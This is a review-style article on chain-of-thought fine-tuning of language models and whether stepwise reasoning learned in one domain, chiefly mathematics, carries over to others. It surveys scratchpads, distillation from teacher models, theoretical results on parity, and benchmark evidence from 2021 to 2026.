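# Fine-tuning language models on chains of thought, and whether the step-by-step skill carries across domains

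## What chain-of-thought fine-tuning is and what a domain-general skill would be

Chain-of-thought fine-tuning trains a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. A developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on examples, each with a question, a worked solution (the chain of thought, or trace) and a final answer. After this training, the model writes its own traces. Many of the examples come from mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Developers hope that a model that has learned to work through equations step by step will do the same with biology questions or programming tasks that the examples didn't cover. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

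The term "chain-of-thought fine-tuning" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of the field, uses it for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given texts, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from its own attempts. The narrow sense covers only SFT on texts that contain a trace.

### One problem, written four ways

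Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of its 30 pupils. How many pencils remain? Training examples can pair this word problem with quite different targets.

| Form | Text the model learns to write |
| --- | --- |
| Answer only | 18 |
| Short chain | The school has 14 × 12 = 168 pencils. The pupils receive 30 × 5 = 150. 168 − 150 = 18. The answer is 18. |
| Long chain | 14 boxes of 12 make 158. Let me check: 14 × 10 = 140 and 14 × 2 = 28, so it is 168, and 158 was wrong. The pupils receive 30 × 5 = 150. 168 − 150 = 18. Going back the other way, 150 + 18 = 168, which fits. The answer is 18. |
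| List of sub-questions | How many pencils did the school buy? How many did the pupils receive? How many remain? |

The short chain splits the problem implicitly. The long chain also includes a mistake, its discovery and a final check, and real long chains often run to thousands of words. The list of sub-questions splits the problem but contains no arithmetic, so a second model, or the same model in a second step, has to answer the questions.

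### The training objective

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call the question $x$ and the target text $y$. In chain-of-thought fine-tuning $y$ consists of a trace followed by an answer. The quantity that training lowers, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write it for the average example, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

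Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th target token, given the question and all the earlier target tokens. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the sum. During training, the earlier tokens always come from the demonstration, even where the model would have written something else, but in use the model continues from its own text, including any mistakes.

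Every token counts equally in the loss, which *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) criticises. If a trace has 200 tokens and the answer has 3, the answer supplies 3 of the 203 terms, or about 1.5%. With a 10,000-token trace, the share drops to 0.03%. These figures assume that all tokens are equally hard to predict, but the answer is usually easier because the trace has just stated it. If the average loss were 0.3 per trace token and 0.05 per answer token, the answer's share in the 200-token case would be about 0.25%, so almost all of the training signal would concern how to write the steps.

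Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, regard this as a defect and add a second round of training on the answer tokens alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the combined score for accuracy and correct layout from 0.759 to 0.805. When they skipped the ordinary first round and trained only on answers, layout got much worse. On one maths test, for example, 59% of Qwen3-8B-Base's outputs were well formed, compared with nearly 100% after training on the whole text. The model therefore does learn something from the trace tokens, but in this case part of what it learns is where to put the answer.

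The formula does not specifically reward a reusable skill. The sum falls when the model learns a general habit of checking its work, but it falls just as well when the model learns the teacher's favourite phrases or a template for pencil problems. Yu and colleagues write that long traces compel a model to internalise causal structure instead of surface correlations. That is a hypothesis about what training does in practice; the objective does not imply it, and their own survey lists studies on both sides. A lower loss also does not guarantee better reasoning. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached a much lower loss than models trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on reasoning tests.

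### The usual recipe

Developers usually produce the traces by distillation rather than writing them by hand. They collect problems with known answers, have a stronger model (the teacher) solve each one several times, discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and train another model (the student) on the rest. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They drew 20,480 problems from a public mathematics collection and had Qwen3-32B write several solutions to each, up to 16,384 tokens long. A program checked the final answers against the key. The main students were Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Training made eight passes through the data in batches of 256, for a total of 640 updates.

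The filter checks only the last line, so a trace with two errors that cancel out, or with a lucky guess, still passes. Yu and colleagues cite work in which selecting traces by the relevance and coherence of their steps improved the student further, so the flawed traces that pass probably limit how much the student improves.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers commonly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner width is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ and run the model as before. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) describes a competition system for educational questions that was trained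 this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote traces for the official problems, and the team trained separate LoRA corrections on them for the two tasks and merged each into a copy of the underlying model.

Two other methods produce similar text. Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction such as "think step by step", or a few worked examples, to the question. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends with the prompt. RL does change the weights, but nobody supplies the solution. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model typically writes 16 attempts at each question, a checker scores them, and the update makes the tokens of the better-than-average attempts more likely. These attempts are on-policy, meaning the model wrote them itself, while a teacher's traces are off-policy. This difference may affect how well each method transfers.

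### Three senses of "another domain"

A skill would be domain-general if a model learned it from worked solutions in one domain and used it to get more answers right in others. Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. Schools once taught Latin and mathematics partly to strengthen reasoning in general, but in 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. With language models, much of the disagreement is over what counts as another domain.

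A new domain most obviously means new subject matter. Ren and colleagues, for example, count programming, graduate science and broad academic knowledge as out of domain for a model trained on mathematics.

Problems within a single subject can have new structures. If the pencil question becomes "how many boxes must the school buy so that at least 18 pencils remain?", the arithmetic is familiar but the steps must be arranged differently. *OMEGA* (2025), a collection of mathematics problems, distinguishes applying a known method to a larger problem from combining methods that the model practised separately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses artificial operations on strings of letters to distinguish four levels of novelty. A test item may involve the operations from training, a new combination of them, a combination of familiar and unfamiliar operations, or only unfamiliar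 ones.

A problem's format can change while its subject and structure stay the same. *SATQuest* (2025) poses the same logic problems in mathematical notation, as stories, and in a machine-readable code. A small amount of RL on the mathematical version barely improved a model's performance on the other two. On the coded version, the model wrote long, flawed arguments in the style it had learned in training.

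Real tests tend to mix the three. A multiple-choice chemistry exam differs from free-form mathematics in subject and format, so a poor result on the exam could come from either.

### Four explanations of a higher score elsewhere

Suppose a model trained only on mathematics traces gains five points on a science test. Developers hope such a gain comes from a transferred procedure, such as splitting the question, keeping track of intermediate results or going back over a doubtful step. A result from Ren and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and its score on a graduate science test rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown contains no science, so the gain cannot be new subject knowledge. But the result doesn't establish that the model learned a procedure from Countdown,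 because the traces are also long and the base model may already have been able to reason this way.

That last possibility is elicitation, in which training brings out an ability the model already gained in pretraining. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show that bringing out such an ability can take very little. They fixed the first two tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's response, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay", and let the model continue. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78% without any change to its weights. The version of the model trained with RL scored 75%. They had chosen the opening using mathematics problems, but it also raised the model's score on a programming test by a factor of at least 1.4. On a second model, Qwen3-14B, an opening chosen the same way improved mathematics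 performance but left the programming score about the same.

Wang and colleagues also traced the effect to Olmo's later pretraining data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. When they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained, opening with "Chicken" gave 37.2%, up from 2.4%. Such a base model has already trained on many reasoning traces, so it is a poor starting point for a transfer experiment.

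Results from small training sets suggest the same thing. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 20 long traces were enough to turn the base model Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model, and 20 examples seem too few to teach the skill from nothing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes more generally, from a set of 1,000 examples, that such training teaches a model to lay out an ability it already has. However, in the 20-trace work, solutions by people and by non-reasoning models were less effective for training than the reasoning model's traces, even after careful editing. This fits less well, because the wording of the examples should matter less if they only prompt the model to use an existing ability.

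Elicitation is hard to distinguish from the transfer of a newly learned procedure. A model fine-tuned on mathematics traces may check its steps in chemistry only because the traces activated a habit it already had from pretraining. The two are equally useful to a user, but the difference matters for predicting where the skill will carry over, because elicitation can't go beyond what the model learned in pretraining.

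Longer answers could raise a model's score by themselves. A transformer, the network design behind these models, sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many consecutive operations it can perform before producing the next token. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that intermediate tokens let a transformer compute more, and that how much more depends on the number of tokens. Without them, standard transformers cannot solve even some simple problems, such as determining whether two points in a graph are connected. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found large gains in practice on tasks where each step needs the result of the previous one, especially in networks with few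 layers.

Length alone is not enough, however. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that replacing the trace with filler reduces accuracy to chance on the most strictly serial tasks. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, some openings produced answers twice as long as "Okay" did but scored below the untouched model. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) likewise found that long outputs often ramble and repeat themselves. To control for length, all answers can be cut at the same number of tokens and scored again. With this control, the "Okay" opening kept its lead from 1,000 tokens upwards. Most comparisons of short and long traces lack such a control, and Yu and colleagues warn that longer traces usually also come with a different structure, harder problems or another teacher.

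The simplest explanation for an apparent gain outside mathematics is that the model learned an answer format. Test software looks for the answer in a particular place, often inside a box command used in mathematical typesetting. If it reads only the box, a model that writes "The correct answer is B" gets no credit. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect in models trained by RL. On 500 school science questions, one model scored 30.6 points above its base model when the software read only the box, but 9.8 points above it when the same outputs were scored by software that accepted a stated answer in either form. Across four pairs of models with seven billion weights and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain, or 77% when other language models read the answers. Format accounted for almost none of the gain in one pair with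 32 billion weights, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked.

SFT has the same problem. Yang and colleagues gained six to seven points on a hard academic exam by asking for a boxed answer, as in their model's mathematics training data, in place of the exam's own response format. The effect can also hide a gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first reported that fine-tuning cost 3.0 points of commonsense accuracy, in all 12 versions of the model. On the same 300 questions with a request for a letter only, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and the claim did not survive. (The letter-only request also stops the model from reasoning at length, so it changes more than the format.)

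An easy check is to track both accuracy and the share of responses with a readable answer during training. In *WildSci* (2026), which trained a model on multiple-choice science questions, that share reached 89% after five steps and levelled off near 95% within twenty. Accuracy kept rising after that, so the later part of the gain needs another explanation.

### The tests that recur

| Test | Contents |
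| --- | --- |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, some for training and some for testing |
| MATH500 | 500 competition mathematics problems with short answers |
| AIME | 30 harder problems a year, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems; a program runs the model's code against test cases |
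| MMLU-Pro | Over 12,000 questions from many academic subjects, with up to ten options each |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of words |

The base models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares all score above 90% on GSM8K before any post-training, so the benchmark is useful mainly for older and smaller models. AIME and GPQA-Diamond have too few questions. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, which is why Yang and colleagues average 64 runs, though repeated runs do not add questions. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points if the questions are treated as a sample, so a gain of two or three points on that benchmark alone is weak evidence of improvement. IFEval instead shows whether training on solutions has damaged the model's ability to do as the user asks.

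### Current practice

Large developers no longer count on transfer from mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade 2, the open model that Yang and colleagues released in March 2026, has 30 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Its SFT data contain about 5.2 million examples for mathematics, 4.2 million for competitive programming, 1.1 million for scientific programming, and 2.7 million for physics, chemistry and biology. They also include more than ten million chat examples, smaller sets for following instructions, using tools, repairing software and working in a terminal, and 4,000 safety examples. Several teacher models wrote the responses. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of those for programming and science, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and its Speciale variant wrote most of those for mathematics. For programming problems with test cases, the developers kept only traces whose code passed.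 For the rest, they generally preferred longer traces, assuming that length reflects more thorough analysis, though the evidence on length makes this rule doubtful.

After SFT, the first stage, the developers ran RL in several domains, one after another or in groups. They also added a stage of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher for the relevant domain scores each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* go further and train more than ten specialised teachers, then merge their abilities into one model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains this choice by noting that as training domains are added, each one supplies only a few examples to any batch, which dilutes its signal.

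With a mixture like this, nobody can tell how much the mathematics traces contributed to a model's GPQA-Diamond score, because the model also trained on millions of science examples. Evidence about transfer has to come from experiments that limit the training data to one domain.

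## The first experiments, 2021 to 2024: small models taught to write out steps

The earliest experiments usually trained models on a single task, because the aim was to get that task right at all. In 2021 large language models could write short programs but often could not predict their output, and GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Researchers at first only hoped that the skill would transfer to other tasks, and they began to measure this seriously in 2023.

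### Scratchpads

In late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* letting a model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before it answers. For 29 + 57, the training text works column by column: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Nye et al. (2021), in *Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models*, fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out the steps in a "scratchpad" solved the task, while models trained on answers alone failed at every size. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, report accuracies on eight-digit sums of over 99% with the steps and about 35%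 without. On sums with nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved with size.

Writing out steps also helped models evaluate polynomials and predict the output of programs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on polynomials got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% when it first wrote out each term. A 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short artificial Python programs rose from 20% to 41.5% when it was trained to list each executed line and the values of the variables after it.

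Steps did not help at first on programs written by people. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of the test tasks and the direct model 10.3%, probably because the traces were too varied to learn from so few examples. Nye and colleagues then added 17,000 programs that the model had written, with traces from a Python interpreter. This raised the scratchpad model to 17.3% and lowered the direct model to 5.1%. Adding more data from other sources raised the scratchpad model to 26.6%.

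Two smaller experiments in the same paper bear on transfer. In one, Nye and colleagues took a model that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained it further to give the sum directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the steps, so the benefit depended on writing them out. In the other, they checked whether learning to trace programs affected the ability to write them. The original model solved 62% of a set of programming problems, and the model trained on traces solved 54%. A gain would have been plausible, since both tasks depend on knowing what Python code does. Nye and colleagues hoped that scratchpad use would become "a transferable skill", so that a model could use its addition algorithm when evaluating polynomials, but they did not test this.

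Researchers have since developed several variants of the scratchpad. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points to two remaining weaknesses. The scratchpad text grows with the computation and becomes hard to use reliably over long sequences, and the format includes no check that each step follows from the previous one.

### Why written steps make a task learnable

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. For example, the string 101101 has four 1s, so its parity is 0.

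| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are four 1s, so the answer is 0. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so someone who knows five of the six bits can only guess. But each entry in the bottom row depends only on the entry before it and the bit above it. The fourth entry, for example, is 1 because the parity so far was 0 and the next bit is 1.

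The task becomes very hard to learn when the model must also learn which bits count. Suppose the six bits above are scattered among twelve, and the other six are irrelevant. There are 924 ways to choose six positions from twelve, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 from 64. Training normally proceeds by small improvements, but a model that has only five of the six positions right still predicts the answer no better than chance. If the training text includes the running parities, the model can learn the positions one at a time. The first running parity always equals the first relevant bit, and it matches any other bit only half the time. Once the model has learned that position, it can learn the next one in the same way.

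Wies and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. They arranged the steps as a tree instead of a running total, taking the parity of neighbouring pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. With these steps in the training data, the number of updates needed to reach any given error rate grows only polynomially with input length. Without them, if half the bits are relevant, the error stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

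They extended the positive result to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time. This requires someone to supply the result of every elementary operation in the calculation, which is feasible for arithmetic but not for most questions people ask.

Their proof also covers the case where the model is in use and builds on its own steps, including any mistakes. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates, each measured when the earlier steps are correct. If 31 steps each fail once in a thousand times, the answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. In an experiment, a transformer easily learned the 32-bit task with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

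Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a corresponding result for a transformer with one layer. If training supplies the correct earlier steps, a single update of the right size is enough. They also corrected the statement of the earlier impossibility result, which holds only for certain worst-case errors in the gradients (the values used to update the weights), not for every small error. In their experiments on 64-bit inputs with 32 relevant bits, the model trained to answer directly stayed at chance, and the model trained on correct steps solved the task. A third model, which had to build on its own steps during training, got better at the steps but never at the answer, because early mistakes spoiled everything after them. A filter that blanked out any step based on uninformative earlier steps fixed this.

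These theorems deal with one task at a time. Kim and Suzuki hand-coded the operation for combining two bits into their model, so training only had to find which positions to combine. A model that had found one hidden set of positions would have to search again to find another. The proofs therefore explain why steps make a hard task learnable, but they don't imply any transfer to a different task.

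### Learning from a large model's solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, October 2021) released GSM8K, a set of math word problems that even the largest models of the time handled poorly. In 2022 researchers found that very large models did much better on such problems when prompted to reason step by step. Small models did not improve, and the prompt lowered accuracy in models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In December 2022 two groups proposed nearly the same remedy, distillation, which trains a small model on reasoning steps written by a large one.

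In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) trained smaller GPT-3 models on step-by-step solutions written by a 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3, keeping only the solutions with correct answers. They covered twelve tasks, each with training and test questions from the same dataset. The table gives the 6.7-billion-weight student model's percentage accuracy on six of them.

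| Task | Prompted to reason, no training | Trained on answers only | Trained on one chain per question | Trained on many chains per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 5.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 1.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | not tested |
| Date Understanding | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 | not tested |
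| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 51.1 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |

Fine-tuning on one chain per question beat fine-tuning on answers alone on seven of the twelve tasks. Sampling more solutions per question, 64 for MultiArith and SVAMP and eight for the others, helped a great deal. On Date Understanding, the student then beat its teacher, which scored 73.9%. Familiar wording may explain some of this success, since many of the datasets use the same question templates in training and test. Ho and colleagues repeated the evaluation with no templates shared between the two and concluded that the students still reasoned to a meaningful degree. They suggested that small models can learn this way because each student needs to reason only in a limited domain, and that the method may not work for tasks that require broad knowledge.

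In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) trained T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, on solutions written mainly by Google's PaLM 540B. They showed PaLM the correct answer before it wrote its steps, which raised the share of usable solutions from 60% to 79% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. Training T5 on these solutions instead of answers alone raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 8.1% to 22.0%. Accuracy also rose on two other sets of arithmetic problems, from 54.2% to 70.4% on MAWPS and from 39.6% to 42.1% on ASDiv. When a calculator corrected T5's arithmetic, its GSM8K score reached 38.2%, so it had often chosen the right steps but miscalculated.

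The researchers trained on one task at a time and did not test transfer between subjects, but they tested longer versions of two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. After training on lists of two words, it got none right with three or four, whether or not the training included chains. In the second, it had to track a coin through a series of flips. Training on chains raised accuracy on three flips from 13.1% to 86.7% but lowered it slightly on four, from 73.8% to 70.5%. A model that had learned the procedure could therefore still fail when a problem needed only one or two more steps. Later experiments with artificial alphabets examined this weakness more closely.

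Both papers report their weakest results on commonsense questions. Magister and colleagues raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 68.1% to 72.0% by training on the reasoning steps supplied with the dataset. Training on solutions from PaLM instead lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%, and solutions from GPT-3 lowered it to 63.8%. They suggest that small models lack the facts these questions require. However, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) lists CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA among the datasets on which chains of thought bring little or no benefit, so the poor results may be due to the questions rather than the training method. Li, Hessel and colleagues did improve models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights on several commonsense tests in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), and found it essential to sample many chains for each question.

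### What a model loses when it specialises in mathematics

Neither group had measured how the training affected the student's other abilities. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) did so a month later in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They started from Flan-T5, a version of T5 already trained to follow instructions. A GPT-3.5 model, code-davinci-002, wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K questions, and they kept the roughly 130,000 solutions with correct answers. They then tested the students on GSM8K, on three other sets of arithmetic problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks on subjects such as dates and causal judgement. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training.

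| Weights | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | BIG-Bench Hard, with chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 29.7 | 4.2 → 20.9 | 3.8 → 14.2 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 13.0 → 38.5 | 10.1 → 23.8 | 6.8 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 23.8 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
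| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 39.7 → 35.6 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The skill carried over to other arithmetic problems, except that the largest model gained almost nothing on ASDiv and got worse on SVAMP. These problems were similar to the training problems, since all four sets contain primary-school arithmetic and differ mainly in the objects counted. Fu and colleagues used held-out questions from the three other sets to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which slightly favored the results on those sets.

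They attribute the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard to limited capacity, arguing that the training shifts a small model's ability from general tasks to mathematics. But most BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer a few fixed options, so random guessing would score well above zero. A score of 0.0% suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a form the scoring could recognise. The timing fits this too, because the score with chains fell to zero by the first checkpoints, while mathematics improved gradually. The students failed these tests as given, but the experiment doesn't establish how much reasoning ability they had lost.

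*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes Llama and GPT models fine-tuned on medical, commonsense or mathematics questions, mostly without reasoning steps in the training answers. Their accuracy when reasoning step by step also fell on average, and it fell more in smaller models. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind, with or without chains of thought, may therefore cause part of this loss.

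### Training on many tasks at once

Flan-T5 itself came from the opposite approach. In October 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues trained models on a very large mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, including nine datasets with chains of thought. According to Fu and colleagues, this showed that smaller models can reason in steps if their instruction training includes some examples of it. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tested each part of the training recipe by leaving it out when training the 3-billion-weight model. The chain-of-thought data contributed to scores on tests that required chains of thought, while other parts contributed to other scores.

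*OPT-IML* (2022) reports somewhat broader gains from a similar experiment on a model with 30 billion weights. Adding reasoning datasets, including the nine from Flan, raised the score on two unseen reasoning tasks from 12.2 to 31.6. That score measures overlap with reference texts that contain chains of thought, so a model could gain points just by starting to write chains. But results also improved on other kinds of unseen tasks, such as word analogies and identifying causes and effects. The largest gains overall came from using just 1% reasoning data.

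Flan included only nine datasets with chains of thought, compared with 1,827 tasks with direct answers, and the smaller Flan models remained poor at reasoning in steps. In May 2023, Kim, Joo and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance in *The CoT Collection* by having OpenAI's Codex write 1.84 million chains for 1,060 tasks and training Flan-T5 on them. (They count each phrasing of a dataset's questions as a task, so there are fewer distinct datasets.) On BIG-Bench Hard, which was not in the training data, accuracy with chains rose from 34.1% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-weight model and from 38.6% to 42.2% for the 11-billion-weight one.

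The gain is smaller than it looks, because Flan-T5 had scored lower when it wrote chains than when it answered directly. The original 3-billion-weight model scored 37.1% when it answered directly, only 1.3 points below the new model with chains. After training, the larger model still did slightly better without chains, at 42.6%. With chains, its score rose from 28.8% to 41.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, but fell from 66.4% to 55.4% on working out the order of three objects from clues.

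Kim and colleagues also tested whether the variety of tasks matters more than the number of examples. Training on 10,000 examples spread over all 1,060 tasks gave better results on BIG-Bench Hard than training on 180,000 examples from the nine older datasets. This is the best evidence from the period that variety matters more, although two other differences may have affected the result. Flan-T5 had already trained on those nine datasets, so it had less left to learn from them, and the chains in the two sets came from different writers.

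Fu's group and Kim's both started from Flan-T5 and tested on BIG-Bench Hard, but got opposite results. Fu's group trained only on mathematics chains, and its models improved at arithmetic but collapsed on other tasks. Kim's group trained on chains from many tasks, and its models improved modestly on unseen ones. These results probably exaggerate the difference, because Kim's group scored multiple-choice tasks by taking the option with the highest probability under the model, so an unreadable answer could not produce a zero. The direction of the difference is still plausible, and it fits the drop in program writing that Nye's group had found. But an improvement after training on a thousand tasks isn't evidence that a skill learned in one domain carries to others, since an unseen task may resemble several of the training tasks. For small models trained on short chains, the work of these years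 produced little evidence that the skill carried beyond closely related problems. Researchers returned to the question in 2025, when they began training stronger models on long chains.

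## Training a model only to split questions

The student models in the early experiments learned from whole solutions, so their results cannot separate the skill of splitting a problem from the skill of solving its parts. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a separate model for each. A decomposer writes up to three sub-questions, and a solver answers them and then the original question. The researchers expected splitting to be easier to distil than solving and to transfer better, because splitting mostly requires understanding the question, while solving also requires knowledge of the subject.

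### How the decomposer learns

In the paper's example, the teacher, GPT-3.5, receives the question "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" with an instruction to write at most three helpful sub-questions and not to answer them. It might write "How old is Messi?", "How old is Ronaldo?" and "Who is older?" If a question needs no splitting, the teacher writes "No decomposition".

The next step is an optional filter. The teacher receives the question again along with the sub-questions it wrote, answers them one by one and gives a final answer. If that answer doesn't match the answer key, the researchers discard the list of sub-questions.

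The student, an open chat model called Vicuna-13B, then trains on the remaining lists by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It learns to turn a question, with any accompanying passage, into a list of sub-questions without answers. Given a new question, the student writes the whole list before a solver, usually GPT-3.5 itself, starts work.

Like the usual filter on traces, this filter checks only the final answer, so it can keep useless sub-questions or reject a good list because the solver got one fact wrong. It still raised the final score from 67.0 to 67.8 on GSM8K and from 55.2 to 58.0 on DROP. DROP's questions are about a passage of text, and many require counting or adding. Its score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

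### Swapping the domains

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained decomposers and solvers on one of these datasets and tested them on the other. In the table, "untrained" means Vicuna without this extra training.

| Decomposer | Solver | Score on GSM8K | Score on DROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.13 | 55.73 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.93 | 47.13 |
| Vicuna, trained on the same dataset | GPT-3.5 | 67.78 | 57.97 |
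| Vicuna, trained on the other dataset | GPT-3.5 | 63.15 | 51.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.13 | 21.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on the same dataset | 51.55 | 20.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on the other dataset | 11.30 | 7.98 |

Wu and colleagues compare the transferred decomposers with the teacher, find only a slight drop, and conclude that decomposition generalises well. The untrained decomposer is a better baseline. Compared with it, training on GSM8K added 3.9 points on DROP, about a third of the 10.8 points that training on DROP itself added. Training on DROP added 0.2 points on GSM8K, or about three test questions. The 3.9-point gain on DROP is probably not sampling noise, since the test has about 9,500 questions, but a second training run could give a different figure.

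The sub-questions suggest that something carried over to DROP. For a DROP question about how many field goals two American football teams kicked in the first half, untrained Vicuna generated sub-questions about which teams played, what they scored and who was ahead at the end. The student trained on GSM8K generated sub-questions about how many field goals each team kicked in the first half, which is what the solver needs. But this DROP question is similar to a school arithmetic problem, so the two domains are not far apart.

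On GSM8K there was little room for improvement, because the solver did almost as well with sub-questions from Vicuna before it was trained to split as with the teacher's. GPT-3.5 scored 20.3 without sub-questions and 65.1 with them, but much of that gain may come from writing out any steps at all. The researchers put the cost of the run without sub-questions at one cent, which at their prices pays for only a handful of output tokens per problem, so GPT-3.5 must have been answering directly. They did not include a run with an ordinary chain of thought, which would have tested how much of the gain came from splitting.

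The transferred solvers look far worse than the transferred decomposers, partly because Vicuna is a much weaker solver than GPT-3.5 regardless of training. But Vicuna solvers trained on the other dataset also scored lower than the untrained Vicuna solver, by 16.8 points on GSM8K and 13.3 on DROP. These drops are the best evidence for the paper's claim, because training a model to split questions in one domain slightly improved results in the other or made no difference.

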